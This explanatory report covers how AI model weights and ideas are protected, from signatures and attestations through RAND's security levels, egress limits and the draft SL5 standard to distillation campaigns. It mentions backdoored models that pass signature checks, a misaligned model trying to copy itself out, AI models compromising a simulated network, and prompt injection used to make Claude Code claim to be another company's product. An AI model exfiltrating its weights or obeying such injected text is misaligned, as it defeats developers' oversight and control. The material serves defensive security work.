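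A signature shows who approved a file but not how they made it or what went into it. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a post by ralphbean on the signing tool's discussion page, describes two other records that can accompany the signature. A provenance statement describes how the publisher built the model. A bill of materials lists the model's components, such as the training datasets, the base model and the software packages it needs. Publishers can sign these records the same way they sign the model.

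A bill of materials is most useful after something has gone wrong. A company that had one for each of its systems could have searched them for torchtriton and known almost at once which machines to examine. But the publisher writes the list, and a signature doesn't prove that it is complete, so a publisher who wanted to hide a dataset could leave it out and still sign the list.

Someone also has to act on these records. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that every outside model, dataset or package must pass before an organisation trains with or deploys it. The publisher supplies signed claims about how it trained the model, including the data, code and settings it used. Other claims cover the release itself, such as whether it includes custom code and what network access it needs. Each claim contains the hash of the file it describes, so nobody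 can attach it to a different file.

The gate checks the file format, verifies any signatures and scans the packages and scripts. It then allows, blocks or quarantines the download and logs the reasons. Many publishers don't sign anything, so the gate is stricter when evidence is missing.

In the paper's example, a team fetches an unsigned model in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the model and records possible fixes, such as converting the file to a safer format or obtaining a signature. A team with a sandbox can also load the model there and watch for suspicious behaviour, such as contacting outside servers. If the team sees any, the gate blocks the model. Tan and colleagues would also give deployed models narrow permissions and limited outbound network access, because they expect some attacks to get through.

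The gate is only a design so far, and the four-page paper reports no experiments. Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate on a re-creation of the PyTorch attack, a collection of malicious files from Hugging Face, and models with planted backdoors. They also plan to measure how much it slows people down and how often it blocks harmless files.

The paper measures coverage as the share of attack steps at which at least one of the gate's rules fires. A gate that flagged every file would get a perfect score, so the results for harmless files will matter just as much. The backdoor test will also need careful interpretation, because its models have inadequate provenance and the gate could quarantine them for that reason without detecting the backdoor. A backdoored model with complete, signed records might pass, and the paper acknowledges that scanning files can't reliably find subtle backdoors.

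### What a valid signature leaves open

The table shows what the signature check would do in several situations, assuming the publisher's key is safe except when an attacker controls the publisher's systems.

| What happened | Signature check | What else might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder at the hub replaced a weight file | Fails | A hash from a trusted source |
| An impostor signed a look-alike model | Passes, unless the user specified the real publisher | The publisher's official website |
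| An intruder in the publisher's systems added malware before signing | Passes | A scan, or a first run in a sandbox |
| Poisoned training data left a backdoor in the model | Passes | Testing, if someone happens to find the trigger |
| The publisher planted a backdoor on purpose | Passes | Testing, or a tip-off from an insider |
| The hub offers an old version with a known flaw | Passes | The publisher's list of current versions |

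An intruder in the publisher's systems is especially dangerous because careful users are the most likely to trust a model the intruder has tampered with and signed. Their checks correctly confirm the right publisher, a valid signature and matching hashes. The public log may later help investigators work out which releases the intruder signed, but people will already have run them.

A dishonest publisher that signs a model file can't easily deny having released that exact file. A researcher who finds a backdoor in it can therefore show who released it, though not who planted the backdoor.

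Publishing the training data doesn't prove that a model is genuine, because outsiders can't confirm that the weights came from that data. A user can check the weights for statistical anomalies or study what happens inside the model as it runs. These methods may find a backdoor, but they can't prove that a model has none.

### Security when the weights are public

Zingg and colleagues ask whether users are better off with a fully transparent model, whose developer publishes the weights, the data and the whole training process. Such a model is harder to inspect than open-source software, although people often assume by analogy that its openness benefits users in the same way. A programmer can read source code, work out what the program will do and find the bugs, but nobody can do this with billions of weights, and the training data is too large to inspect thoroughly.

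Users can check more when a model's weights are open. With a closed model, they send requests to the company and must trust it to answer with the model it advertised, though they may notice a substitution by comparing new answers with earlier ones. With open weights, they can verify hashes and signatures, examine the model directly, and keep using a version they have tested, which the developer can't take away or quietly change.

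The same access helps attackers, who can study the weights to design better attacks. Knowing the data and the training process can help them further. Defenders can use that knowledge too, but they have no equivalent of a software patch, because repairs that take few resources tend not to last. Zingg and colleagues therefore think openness currently brings less security than people expect. They don't recommend any one level of openness, but they suggest that the best choice for some purposes may be a model with open weights and an open training process but private data. They also expect the balance to shift as tools improve.

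Open weights are a clear advantage if the worry is that someone has tampered with a model on its way to the user, but they help much less if the worry is that the developer is dishonest.

A developer no longer needs to keep a model's weights secret once it has published them. Their integrity matters more, if anything, because so many copies circulate. People compress open models to fit smaller machines, fine-tune them for new tasks and upload the results. Compressing or fine-tuning a model changes its hashes, so Heron's signature doesn't cover a compressed copy of its model. Whoever made the copy has to sign it, and the user has to trust that person as well as Heron. A bill of materials can at least name the original model.

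Developers also lose control over how people use the model. A signature doesn't stop anyone from removing the safeguards, because someone who wants an unguarded model won't mind that the hashes no longer match. If the developer discovers a dangerous flaw after release, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch. Companies that run an open model for their own customers have more control, because those customers see only the interface and can't remove the filters the company puts around the model. These companies still have to protect conversations and other private data.

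### The December 2026 warning about cryptography

Digital signatures rely on mathematical problems that nobody should be able to solve in a reasonable time. If someone could work out Heron's private key from its public key, they could sign a malicious model as Heron, and the model would pass the check in step 4.

On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It said this was because leading AI companies had told the government about recent discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The NSA didn't name the companies or the methods at risk in its announcement. As Sabin (2026) points out in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, it also didn't say whether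 the discoveries went beyond those already public.

The NSA and two other US bodies said in a joint statement that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as quoted in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw no immediate threat, according to a news report collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, nevertheless urged organisations to switch to quantum-resistant encryption as soon as possible.

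The NSA advisory tells organisations to look out for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. Elliptic curves are the mathematical basis of many signatures, and the numbers give their size in bits. The warning covers P-256, one of the most widely used curves, but not RSA, an older method. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) concludes from this that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that P-384 and RSA may do as a stopgap.

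Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already called for P-384 or RSA with long keys, so the same list might have appeared without any new attack. But two days later, Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, reported that from March 15, 2027, Google's Chrome browser would reject website certificates that depend on an authority's P-256 key, as about a quarter of current ones do. Chrome will still accept P-384 and RSA, which fits Valsorda's reading, though Google may just be following the NSA's advice.

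Model signatures rely on the methods under suspicion. The security firm Trail of Bits noted in 2024 that Sigstore used elliptic-curve signatures and the SHA-256 hash by default. Sigstore assigns that combination to P-256 keys, the kind users get by following the model-signing tool's instructions for making a key. If Valsorda is right, the usual way to sign a model is weaker than its users believe. Hashes use a different kind of mathematics and appear in neither the NSA's announcement nor the list of algorithms that Valsorda quotes. A user who gets the correct hash from a source they trust can still detect a changed file.

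If a signature scheme is broken in the future, people who later download a model with only the old signature could no longer rely on it to check that the model is genuine. Publishers may therefore have to sign old releases again. The break would not harm someone who had already verified and stored a genuine copy.

Some precautions are already available. The model-signing tool accepts P-384 keys held in hardware devices, and Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes changes that let organisations running Sigstore choose which signing methods to accept. A lasting solution will take longer. Sigstore (2025) chose a post-quantum method called ML-DSA for early experiments and plans to bring it to its own services later. Slides from OpenSSF's *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (2026) list signatures of 3,309 bytes for one version of ML-DSA, compared with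 about 70 for P-256. The difference is negligible next to a model of many gigabytes, but it adds up in a public log that also serves much of the software industry. Transparency.dev's conference talk *Simplicity through Transparency* presents a redesign of Sigstore around the log to deal with this.

In the same week as the NSA's warning, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind ML-DSA. Otto's report links this to the warning, while Valsorda considers it a separate and purely theoretical result. Sabin cites independent cryptographers who found that the method needs far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. The finding is little reason to delay the switch, but a good reason to build signing tools that can change methods again.

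A more ordinary fault in Sigstore became public on December 3. *No, not RSA-2048*, by the software company Chainguard, explained that Sigstore had accepted a kind of malformed key. An attacker who stole a single login credential could have used this to keep forging signatures long after the ten-minute certificate expired. The maintainers fixed the fault on November 22, the day Chainguard reported it. The fixes cover the Python software that the model-signing tool depends on, so people who verify models with that tool need to update.

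## How can model weights be protected from theft?

A developer that keeps its weights private has to control who can access them, what those people can do with them and how much data can leave the network, because signing a model file can reveal changes to it but can't prevent copying. These controls can make theft much slower and harder, but *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) concluded that standard products and practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

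### Why thieves want the weights

Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, according to RAND. A rival building an equally good model would need similar computing power, plus the data and know-how. A thief with the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which the weights may reveal. By 2024, at least one leading model, and arguably two, had permanently leaked.

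Weights are also easier to guard than the other ingredients. Much of the training data comes from public sources, and many engineers have to know the architecture and could leak it from memory. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and most staff can do their jobs without reading the whole file.

The developer can't keep the weights only in offline storage, because the model uses them to produce every token. Customers expect answers at any hour, so many servers hold copies in memory at once. Researchers also need the weights to fine-tune the model and study how it works, and some customers run the model on their own premises. Each of these uses adds machines, software and people that a thief could exploit.

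### Five attackers and five levels

RAND listed 38 routes to model weights in nine groups, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. Most have worked in real attacks on other targets. For example, hackers got into the network of the American retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning system. A few routes have no public evidence of use, but RAND included them because several experts said they had happened, or because most of the experts who commented thought them likely.

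A strong defence against one route to theft can leave others open. For example, a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials, security staff at leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. It divided attackers into five classes by their resources and asked the experts how likely a single operation by each class was to succeed through each attack route. Scores run from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). Eight routes scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for states, so a company that worries only about criminals may never have considered them.

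Each of the five security levels should stop the attacker in the same row of the table, and each includes all the measures of the levels below it. The resources are upper limits for one operation.

| Level | Attacker | Resources | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Access controls, logs, multifactor login, regular software updates |
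| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, hardware login keys, security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access | A few central copies, restricted interfaces, approval by two people, staff vetting |
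| SL4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million, state infrastructure | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on output, encryption during use |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | Complete network isolation or purpose-built secure hardware, strict limits on suppliers |

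The higher levels also need more independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if it should hold after all the others have failed. The extra layers are meant to protect the weights against zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed.

The scores are rough summaries of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. They also describe attacks on an average technology company with SL1 security, so they don't show how well the protections at SL3 or SL4 would work. Experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed deeply about the last two. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

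RAND says the levels are a guide for security teams, not a compliance standard. A developer's claim to have reached SL3 is therefore a self-assessment unless someone else has verified it.

### Limiting who can touch the weights

Reducing the number of copies is a good first step, because a thief will look for the least protected one. At SL2, staff can still copy weights from one server to another if they protect each copy properly. At SL3 they can't, and the developer keeps the weights in a few central locations, gives no more than 20 people the ability to copy them, and requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy.

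People who work with the remaining copies rarely need the file itself. Suppose a researcher wants to fine-tune a model. Ordinary tools would load all the weights onto a machine the researcher controls, where copying them is easy. RAND suggests three safer arrangements:

- The researcher sends requests to a service that does the calculations and returns only the results. For ordinary use, text goes in and tokens come out. For fine-tuning, one function runs an input through the model, and another passes corrections back through it.
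- The researcher can run any code in a secure environment, but only a small amount of data can come out, such as 400 kilobytes an hour.
- The researcher works freely in a room with no network connection, and guards make sure that no electronic device enters or leaves.

The first arrangement requires careful design, because even a function that returns one weight at a time would let someone extract them all by calling it repeatedly. The second and third are more flexible and therefore riskier, so RAND would cap them at 100 and 50 people respectively. All three make some research harder because they are incompatible with much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings, which gives the user full access to the weights.

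An engineer who can't read the weights may still be able to change the code that protects them. At SL3, two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and the developer must remove ways to skip this review, such as an emergency option. SL4 adds a delay of about 24 hours. Without it, an attacker who has taken over two employees' accounts could propose a change and approve it overnight. The delay works only if someone reads the proposed changes, and approval by two people fails if both are dishonest or if the second approves everything out of habit.

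Encryption protects weights on a stolen disk or in an intercepted transfer, unless the thief also has the key. RAND calls for it from SL1 onwards, with stronger encryption and a dedicated system for the keys at SL2. Encryption doesn't help much against an intruder on a server running the model, because that server has to decrypt the weights to use them. At SL4, RAND therefore calls for decrypting them only inside a trusted execution environment that runs only approved code. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though it wasn't ready for production on AI chips in 2024.

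SL2 isn't meant to stop insiders, which leaves a large gap. SL3 requires background checks for all employees, extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems, and an easy way to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of stealing data, which found that people had noticed something worrying before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. Reporting is therefore worthwhile, but in most cases nobody noticed anything. Interfaces and approval rules are important because they limit what an employee can steal even when vetting has failed.

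Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of clearance for staff, but they doubt that private vetting is enough against the most capable states and leave open whether companies will need the government's help. They also treat a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider threat. Background checks are no use against such a model, but many of the technical limits would still apply.

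### How slowly can the weights leave?

Model weights can take up terabytes, while a model's answers are much smaller. An egress limit caps the rate at which data can leave the system, so the connection can carry answers but copying out the weights takes a long time, even for an intruder who has bypassed every other control.

Two terabytes of weights, or 16 trillion bits, would take about 1.9 days to transfer out at 100 megabits a second, a common speed for a home connection. Limiting the rate to 1 megabit a second would extend this to about 185 days, giving the security team more time to detect the theft.

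RAND's example for SL4 is much stricter, capping outgoing data at 5% of the size of the weights per year. For this model, that is about 25 kilobits a second, so a full copy would take 20 years.

A thief may not need a full copy. Models can still perform decently with only four bits per weight, so a compressed copy of a 16-bit model would be a quarter of the size. Many models also consist partly of separate "experts", only some of which process each token, so part of the file might be enough to provide a dangerous capability. RAND advises developers to assume that a useful copy would be at most a tenth of the model's full size.

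| Speed limit | Full weights (2 TB) | Four-bit copy (500 GB) | RAND's cautious assumption (200 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days | 11 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days | 19 days |
| About 25 kilobits a second | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |

A limit of 1 megabit a second looks much less safe in the last column, because the developer would have to detect the theft within three weeks and some intruders go unnoticed for years.

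Stricter limits get in the way of legitimate use. If a token takes up about four bytes, a limit of 25 kilobits a second allows roughly 800 tokens a second, which could serve a small research team but is far too little for a popular chatbot. A company could run many protected sites, each with its own copy and its own limit, but an intruder who reached several sites could take data from them simultaneously. The experts argued heatedly about this control, with some calling it extremely useful and cheap and others calling it ineffective and very harmful to normal work. They may have had different uses in mind, since a slow connection matters much less for a model that only the developer's own staff use.

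The output limit also has to apply to all accounts combined. As an example for SL3, RAND suggests allowing each approved researcher one gigabyte of output a month, with a maximum of 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could take 600 gigabytes a year, more than half of a one-terabyte model and far above the total limit of 1% a year that RAND suggests.

At SL4 the developer has to enforce the limit in hardware, for example with a cable that can't carry data any faster. An intruder who controls a server remotely could switch off a software limit but couldn't replace the cable.

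Even a perfect limit leaves several kinds of theft and misuse open:

- Someone can carry the weights out on a drive, or steal a copy kept outside the protected network.
- An intruder can use the model where it is, without copying it.
- Someone can damage or alter the weights, since that requires sending data in rather than out.
- A rival can still use distillation, since the limit has to let answers through.
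- Small secrets such as passwords and research ideas can leave in seconds.

RAND's SL5 measures restrict data leaving on storage devices as well as over cables. No more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave a fully isolated network in any form, and several people must review and approve each transfer. At that rate, two terabytes of weights would take 40 months to leave, but 200 gigabytes would take only four, so the rule depends heavily on the reviewers.

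### The draft standard for SL5

In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force wants leading developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 of its standard, from March 2026, focuses on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and trained staff.

Thiergart and colleagues assume the same attacker as RAND's top class, about 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. But they aim to protect more than RAND does, including research and software that could help a rival build a similar model, and they want to prevent sabotage as well as theft.

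One drastic way to protect model weights is to run the model on a network with no connection to the outside world and give the public no access to it. This approach is mainly meant for a company close to automating its own AI research, which might earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access. A company that wanted to sell access would need another design, such as RAND's proposed secure device, which stores the weights and can run or fine-tune the model but can never output the weights.

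The isolated network can link several offices and data centres through encrypted connections. Each connection uses two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Everyone who uses the network has to work in a hardened facility.

This network contains smaller, stricter zones called weight enclaves, which hold the weights and every system that needs direct access to them. Only code that the developer has tested and signed can run there, and nobody can write and run code interactively. Researchers and AI systems can still run experimental code on the wider isolated network, in confined environments away from the weights.

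A physical limit on bandwidth restricts how fast data can leave each enclave. Thiergart and colleagues regard this limit as a backstop that should work even if every detector misses the theft. They acknowledge that it works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it, and they haven't yet specified the speed. To save bandwidth, they suggest deleting the model's private reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or having the model send out a short research plan for a weaker model to carry out.

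This limit is a serious problem for training one model across several sites. Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. But the sites have to keep exchanging updates so that their copies of the weights stay the same. An uncompressed update contains one number for every weight, so it can be about as large as the model. A connection slow enough to prevent theft of the weights is therefore too slow for sending these updates.

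The draft requires larger transfers to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training could work with one exchange a day, but they concede that training across sites may be infeasible. That would be a serious limitation for companies whose largest training runs need more power or chips than one site can supply. The task force is asking for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance connections could be safe enough to relax the rule, and for ways of training that need fewer exchanges.

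Other open questions include whether suitable chips will be available in time, how far an enclave must be from its surroundings, and whether a company can credibly certify its own buildings. The answers could change the design considerably. For now, the draft is most useful as a list of what a developer would have to start building years before needing SL5.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

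Even if a developer protected its weights perfectly, others could still obtain the ideas behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these ideas, which include new architectures, training methods and ways to run models more cheaply. It cites an estimate that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

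Stolen weights give the thief one working model immediately, while a stolen idea is worth little to someone without the chips, data and engineers to use it. But a rival that has these could apply the idea to every model it builds from then on. For example, a company that had stolen the method of training models on human preferences before it was published could have made each of its later models more useful.

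An egress limit does almost nothing to protect ideas, because some of the most valuable ones take only a few sentences to explain. Participants in the study said the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Ideas also exist in many places, including code, documents, messages, screens and people's memories.

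Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack routes, six of which are new to the framework. They include looking over someone's shoulder, hiring or questioning former employees, and drawing secrets out of people in conversation. The 20 experts they consulted worried most about routes that involve people. They also thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and careless former staff. An internal coding assistant can also leak secrets if it has read the whole codebase and answers questions from people not cleared to see all of it.

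The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets among groups so that few people know all of them. The study describes five insight security levels, matched to the same five attackers:

- The first level adds only a few basic measures to ordinary weight security.
- At the second, teams share sensitive research only with people who need it.
- The third makes the groups formal, labels documents by sensitivity and monitors what passes between groups.
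- The fourth separates the groups' data with encryption and restricts travel and remote work.
- At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive groups, all work happens at approved secure sites, and some staff may have to live there.

These rules interfere with research more than weight security does, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, which strict compartments would prevent. The experts mostly agreed that strong measures were necessary against states and very burdensome, but they disagreed about when the secrets justified that burden.

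A company can choose different security levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of SL4 for weights and SL2 for insights. They take no position on which ideas should stay secret. Some aren't worth protecting because another company will discover them within weeks, so it makes sense to reserve the strictest rules for the few ideas likely to stay secret and valuable for years. Weights need protection even if the insights are well guarded, since a thief who studies them can learn some of the methods.

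### Do the 2024 attacker classes still hold?

RAND warned that its feasibility scores reflected conditions at the time and might change substantially. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues nevertheless reprinted the five attacker classes unchanged in July 2026, including their headcounts and budgets. Those figures are useful only if skilled hacking still requires skilled people, which AI has made much less certain.

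*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on December 1, 2026, reports that both OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, without human help in every run they completed. The network had stronger security than AISI's earlier tests, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), that model succeeded in all 12 runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

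The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. They also didn't have to steal terabytes of weights through a slow connection.

Even so, the budgets in RAND's table no longer seem right for attacks through software. An amateur in the lowest class has up to $1,000 and several days, enough for five runs at the median cost. Compromising a hardened network took far more expertise from an attacker in 2024, but a model can now supply that expertise if the attacker has one that will comply with the requests.

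These models still fall short of the strongest human attackers. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. The results give no reason to think that an amateur with an AI model now matches a state's 1,000 experts. States can use the same models, and they also have agents, front companies and access to communication networks, which a model can't supply.

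The classes remain more reliable for attacks that depend on people or physical access, because someone still has to bribe an engineer, enter a data centre or tamper with a shipment of servers. AI may help plan these attacks, but neither test measured that.

Attacker classes would be more useful if they were defined by what attackers can do instead of what they spend, because the definitions would stay meaningful when the price of an attack falls. OpenAI does something similar for its models. A model reaches the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold.

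RAND places each security measure at the lowest level whose attacker could use the route that the measure blocks. So if a lone hacker with an AI model can now find unknown flaws, measures against such flaws, including independent layers of defence and faster updates, belong at SL2 instead of SL3 or above. RAND gives production systems 21 days to install security updates at SL2 and seven days for critical ones at SL3, and both periods look long when an attack can take an afternoon.

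Controls whose effectiveness doesn't depend on the attacker's skill should remain useful longer. A physically slow connection limits how fast even a skilled hacker can copy out the weights, and making fewer copies leaves fewer to steal. Developers have good reason to adopt these controls earlier than they would by following the 2024 levels, especially for models that are good at hacking. AISI had to turn off the safeguards to run its test, and a thief who stole the weights could remove them too.

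## Can a model be copied through its public interface?

A company without access to a model's weights can still send the model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. This produces an imitation rather than an exact copy, and there is little public evidence of how good the imitations are. Developers can make this copying slower and more expensive, but they can't prevent it entirely while they sell access to the public, and most of their defences also burden honest customers.

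Researchers have also recovered actual weights from a model's answers, but only for a small part of the model. The table compares both methods with stealing the weight file.

| Method | What the copier gets | What the copier needs | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing the weight file | The model itself | A way into the developer's systems, or help from an insider | Access controls, encryption, egress limits |
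| Recovering weights from answers | So far, one layer | Detailed scores for possible tokens | Limits on the scores an interface reveals |
| Distillation | A different model with some of the same abilities | Ordinary answers in bulk | Checks on accounts, usage and output |

### Recovering one layer

Before an LLM chooses a token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The last layer produces these scores by multiplying a much shorter list of numbers by a large table of weights. In one version of Meta's LLaMA, a list of 4,096 numbers becomes 32,000 scores. Because the shorter list determines all the scores, they follow a pattern. Someone who collects enough scores can work out the length of the list and reconstruct the table, apart from an unknown mathematical transformation.

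In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this to commercial models with OpenAI's permission. They recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found the length of the short list and estimated that recovering the whole last layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000, depending on the version. They chose not to recover it so that those weights would stay secure. OpenAI confirmed the sizes, and the researchers deleted the data.

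The last layer holds only a small share of a model's weights: about 131 million, or 2%, in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and 0.4% in the 65-billion-parameter version. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the other layers.

The method relied on two interface features that let users see the probabilities of the most likely tokens and raise or lower the score of any token. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. The paper's suggested fixes include removing score adjustment or forbidding the use of both features in the same request, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. But programmers use score adjustment for legitimate purposes, such as keeping a model's output within a required format.

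*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes the same leak and argues that providers don't need to change their practices. Customers can use the leaked information to detect when a provider has changed the model.

### How distillation works

A company that wants its model to write better code can send a stronger model thousands of programming tasks, collect the answers and fine-tune its own model on them. It can also have the stronger model invent new tasks or grade the weaker model's attempts. The weaker model may come to perform about as well as the stronger one on the chosen tasks, though it still has its own architecture and weights.

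Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes this authorised use from adversarial distillation. The current dispute is about distilling another company's model without permission.

Encrypting or isolating the weights does not prevent copying through the public interface, because the copier can work without the weights file, using the answers that the servers have to send to paying customers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) points out that thieves of trade secrets used to have to break into a company, whereas a distiller can use the same access as any customer.

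### The campaigns that developers reported

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

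Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses, payment patterns and other details of the requests. Some details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans, and it moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Partner companies confirmed some of these claims, but Anthropic didn't publish the logs that outsiders would need to check them.

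A larger accusation followed in June, when Anthropic told two US senators in a letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba had illicitly extracted Claude's capabilities, using almost 25,000 accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

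Other developers gave similar accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation at the end of September. Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make its Gemini model reveal its full reasoning. It didn't name the culprit, and it said attempts to copy Gemini came from companies and researchers all over the world.

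### The September 2026 warning

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

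The agencies listed the American models that each company had used, and often the purpose. Moonshot, for example, took significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. MiniMax used prompt injection to try to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that it was a MiniMax product. The agencies also described how the companies hid their activity, such as by sending requests through intermediaries that strip identifying details and switching automatically to another route when a provider blocked one.

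The attributions are detailed, but the agencies mostly state conclusions without the data behind them, and some details look wrong. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had already published. The evidence may be sound and the summaries careless, but these details are a reason not to rely on every line. The claim about the Chinese government has less support than the claims about the companies. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies presented it as an inference, without direct evidence of state direction.

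None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson urged the United States to stop making unfounded accusations. In the state-run Global Times, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The ministry's reported response doesn't address the alleged fraudulent accounts.

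### Defences and what they cost honest users

Identity checks are meant to stop one company from opening thousands of accounts under false names. Anthropic has tightened its checks on students, security researchers and start-ups because distillers had most often exploited the programmes for these groups. Honest applicants now have to prove more about themselves, and a regional ban shuts out honest customers too. Resellers weaken both measures because the provider sees only the reseller's accounts, not the company using them, and the reseller can replace an account that Anthropic bans.

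Rate limits cap how many requests an account can send in a given time. The alleged Alibaba campaign averaged only about 26 exchanges a day per account. Some accounts probably sent far more, but a programmer using a coding agent could easily exceed that average in an afternoon. A limit strict enough to stop the campaign would make the service useless to many paying customers. The US agencies recommend both rate limits and monitoring for suspicious usage, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum, though an honest company starting a large project might do the same.

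Detecting coordinated accounts is more promising, because distillers need many answers about the same skills. In Anthropic's example, a single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is building a training set. Shared payment methods and synchronized requests are other clues.

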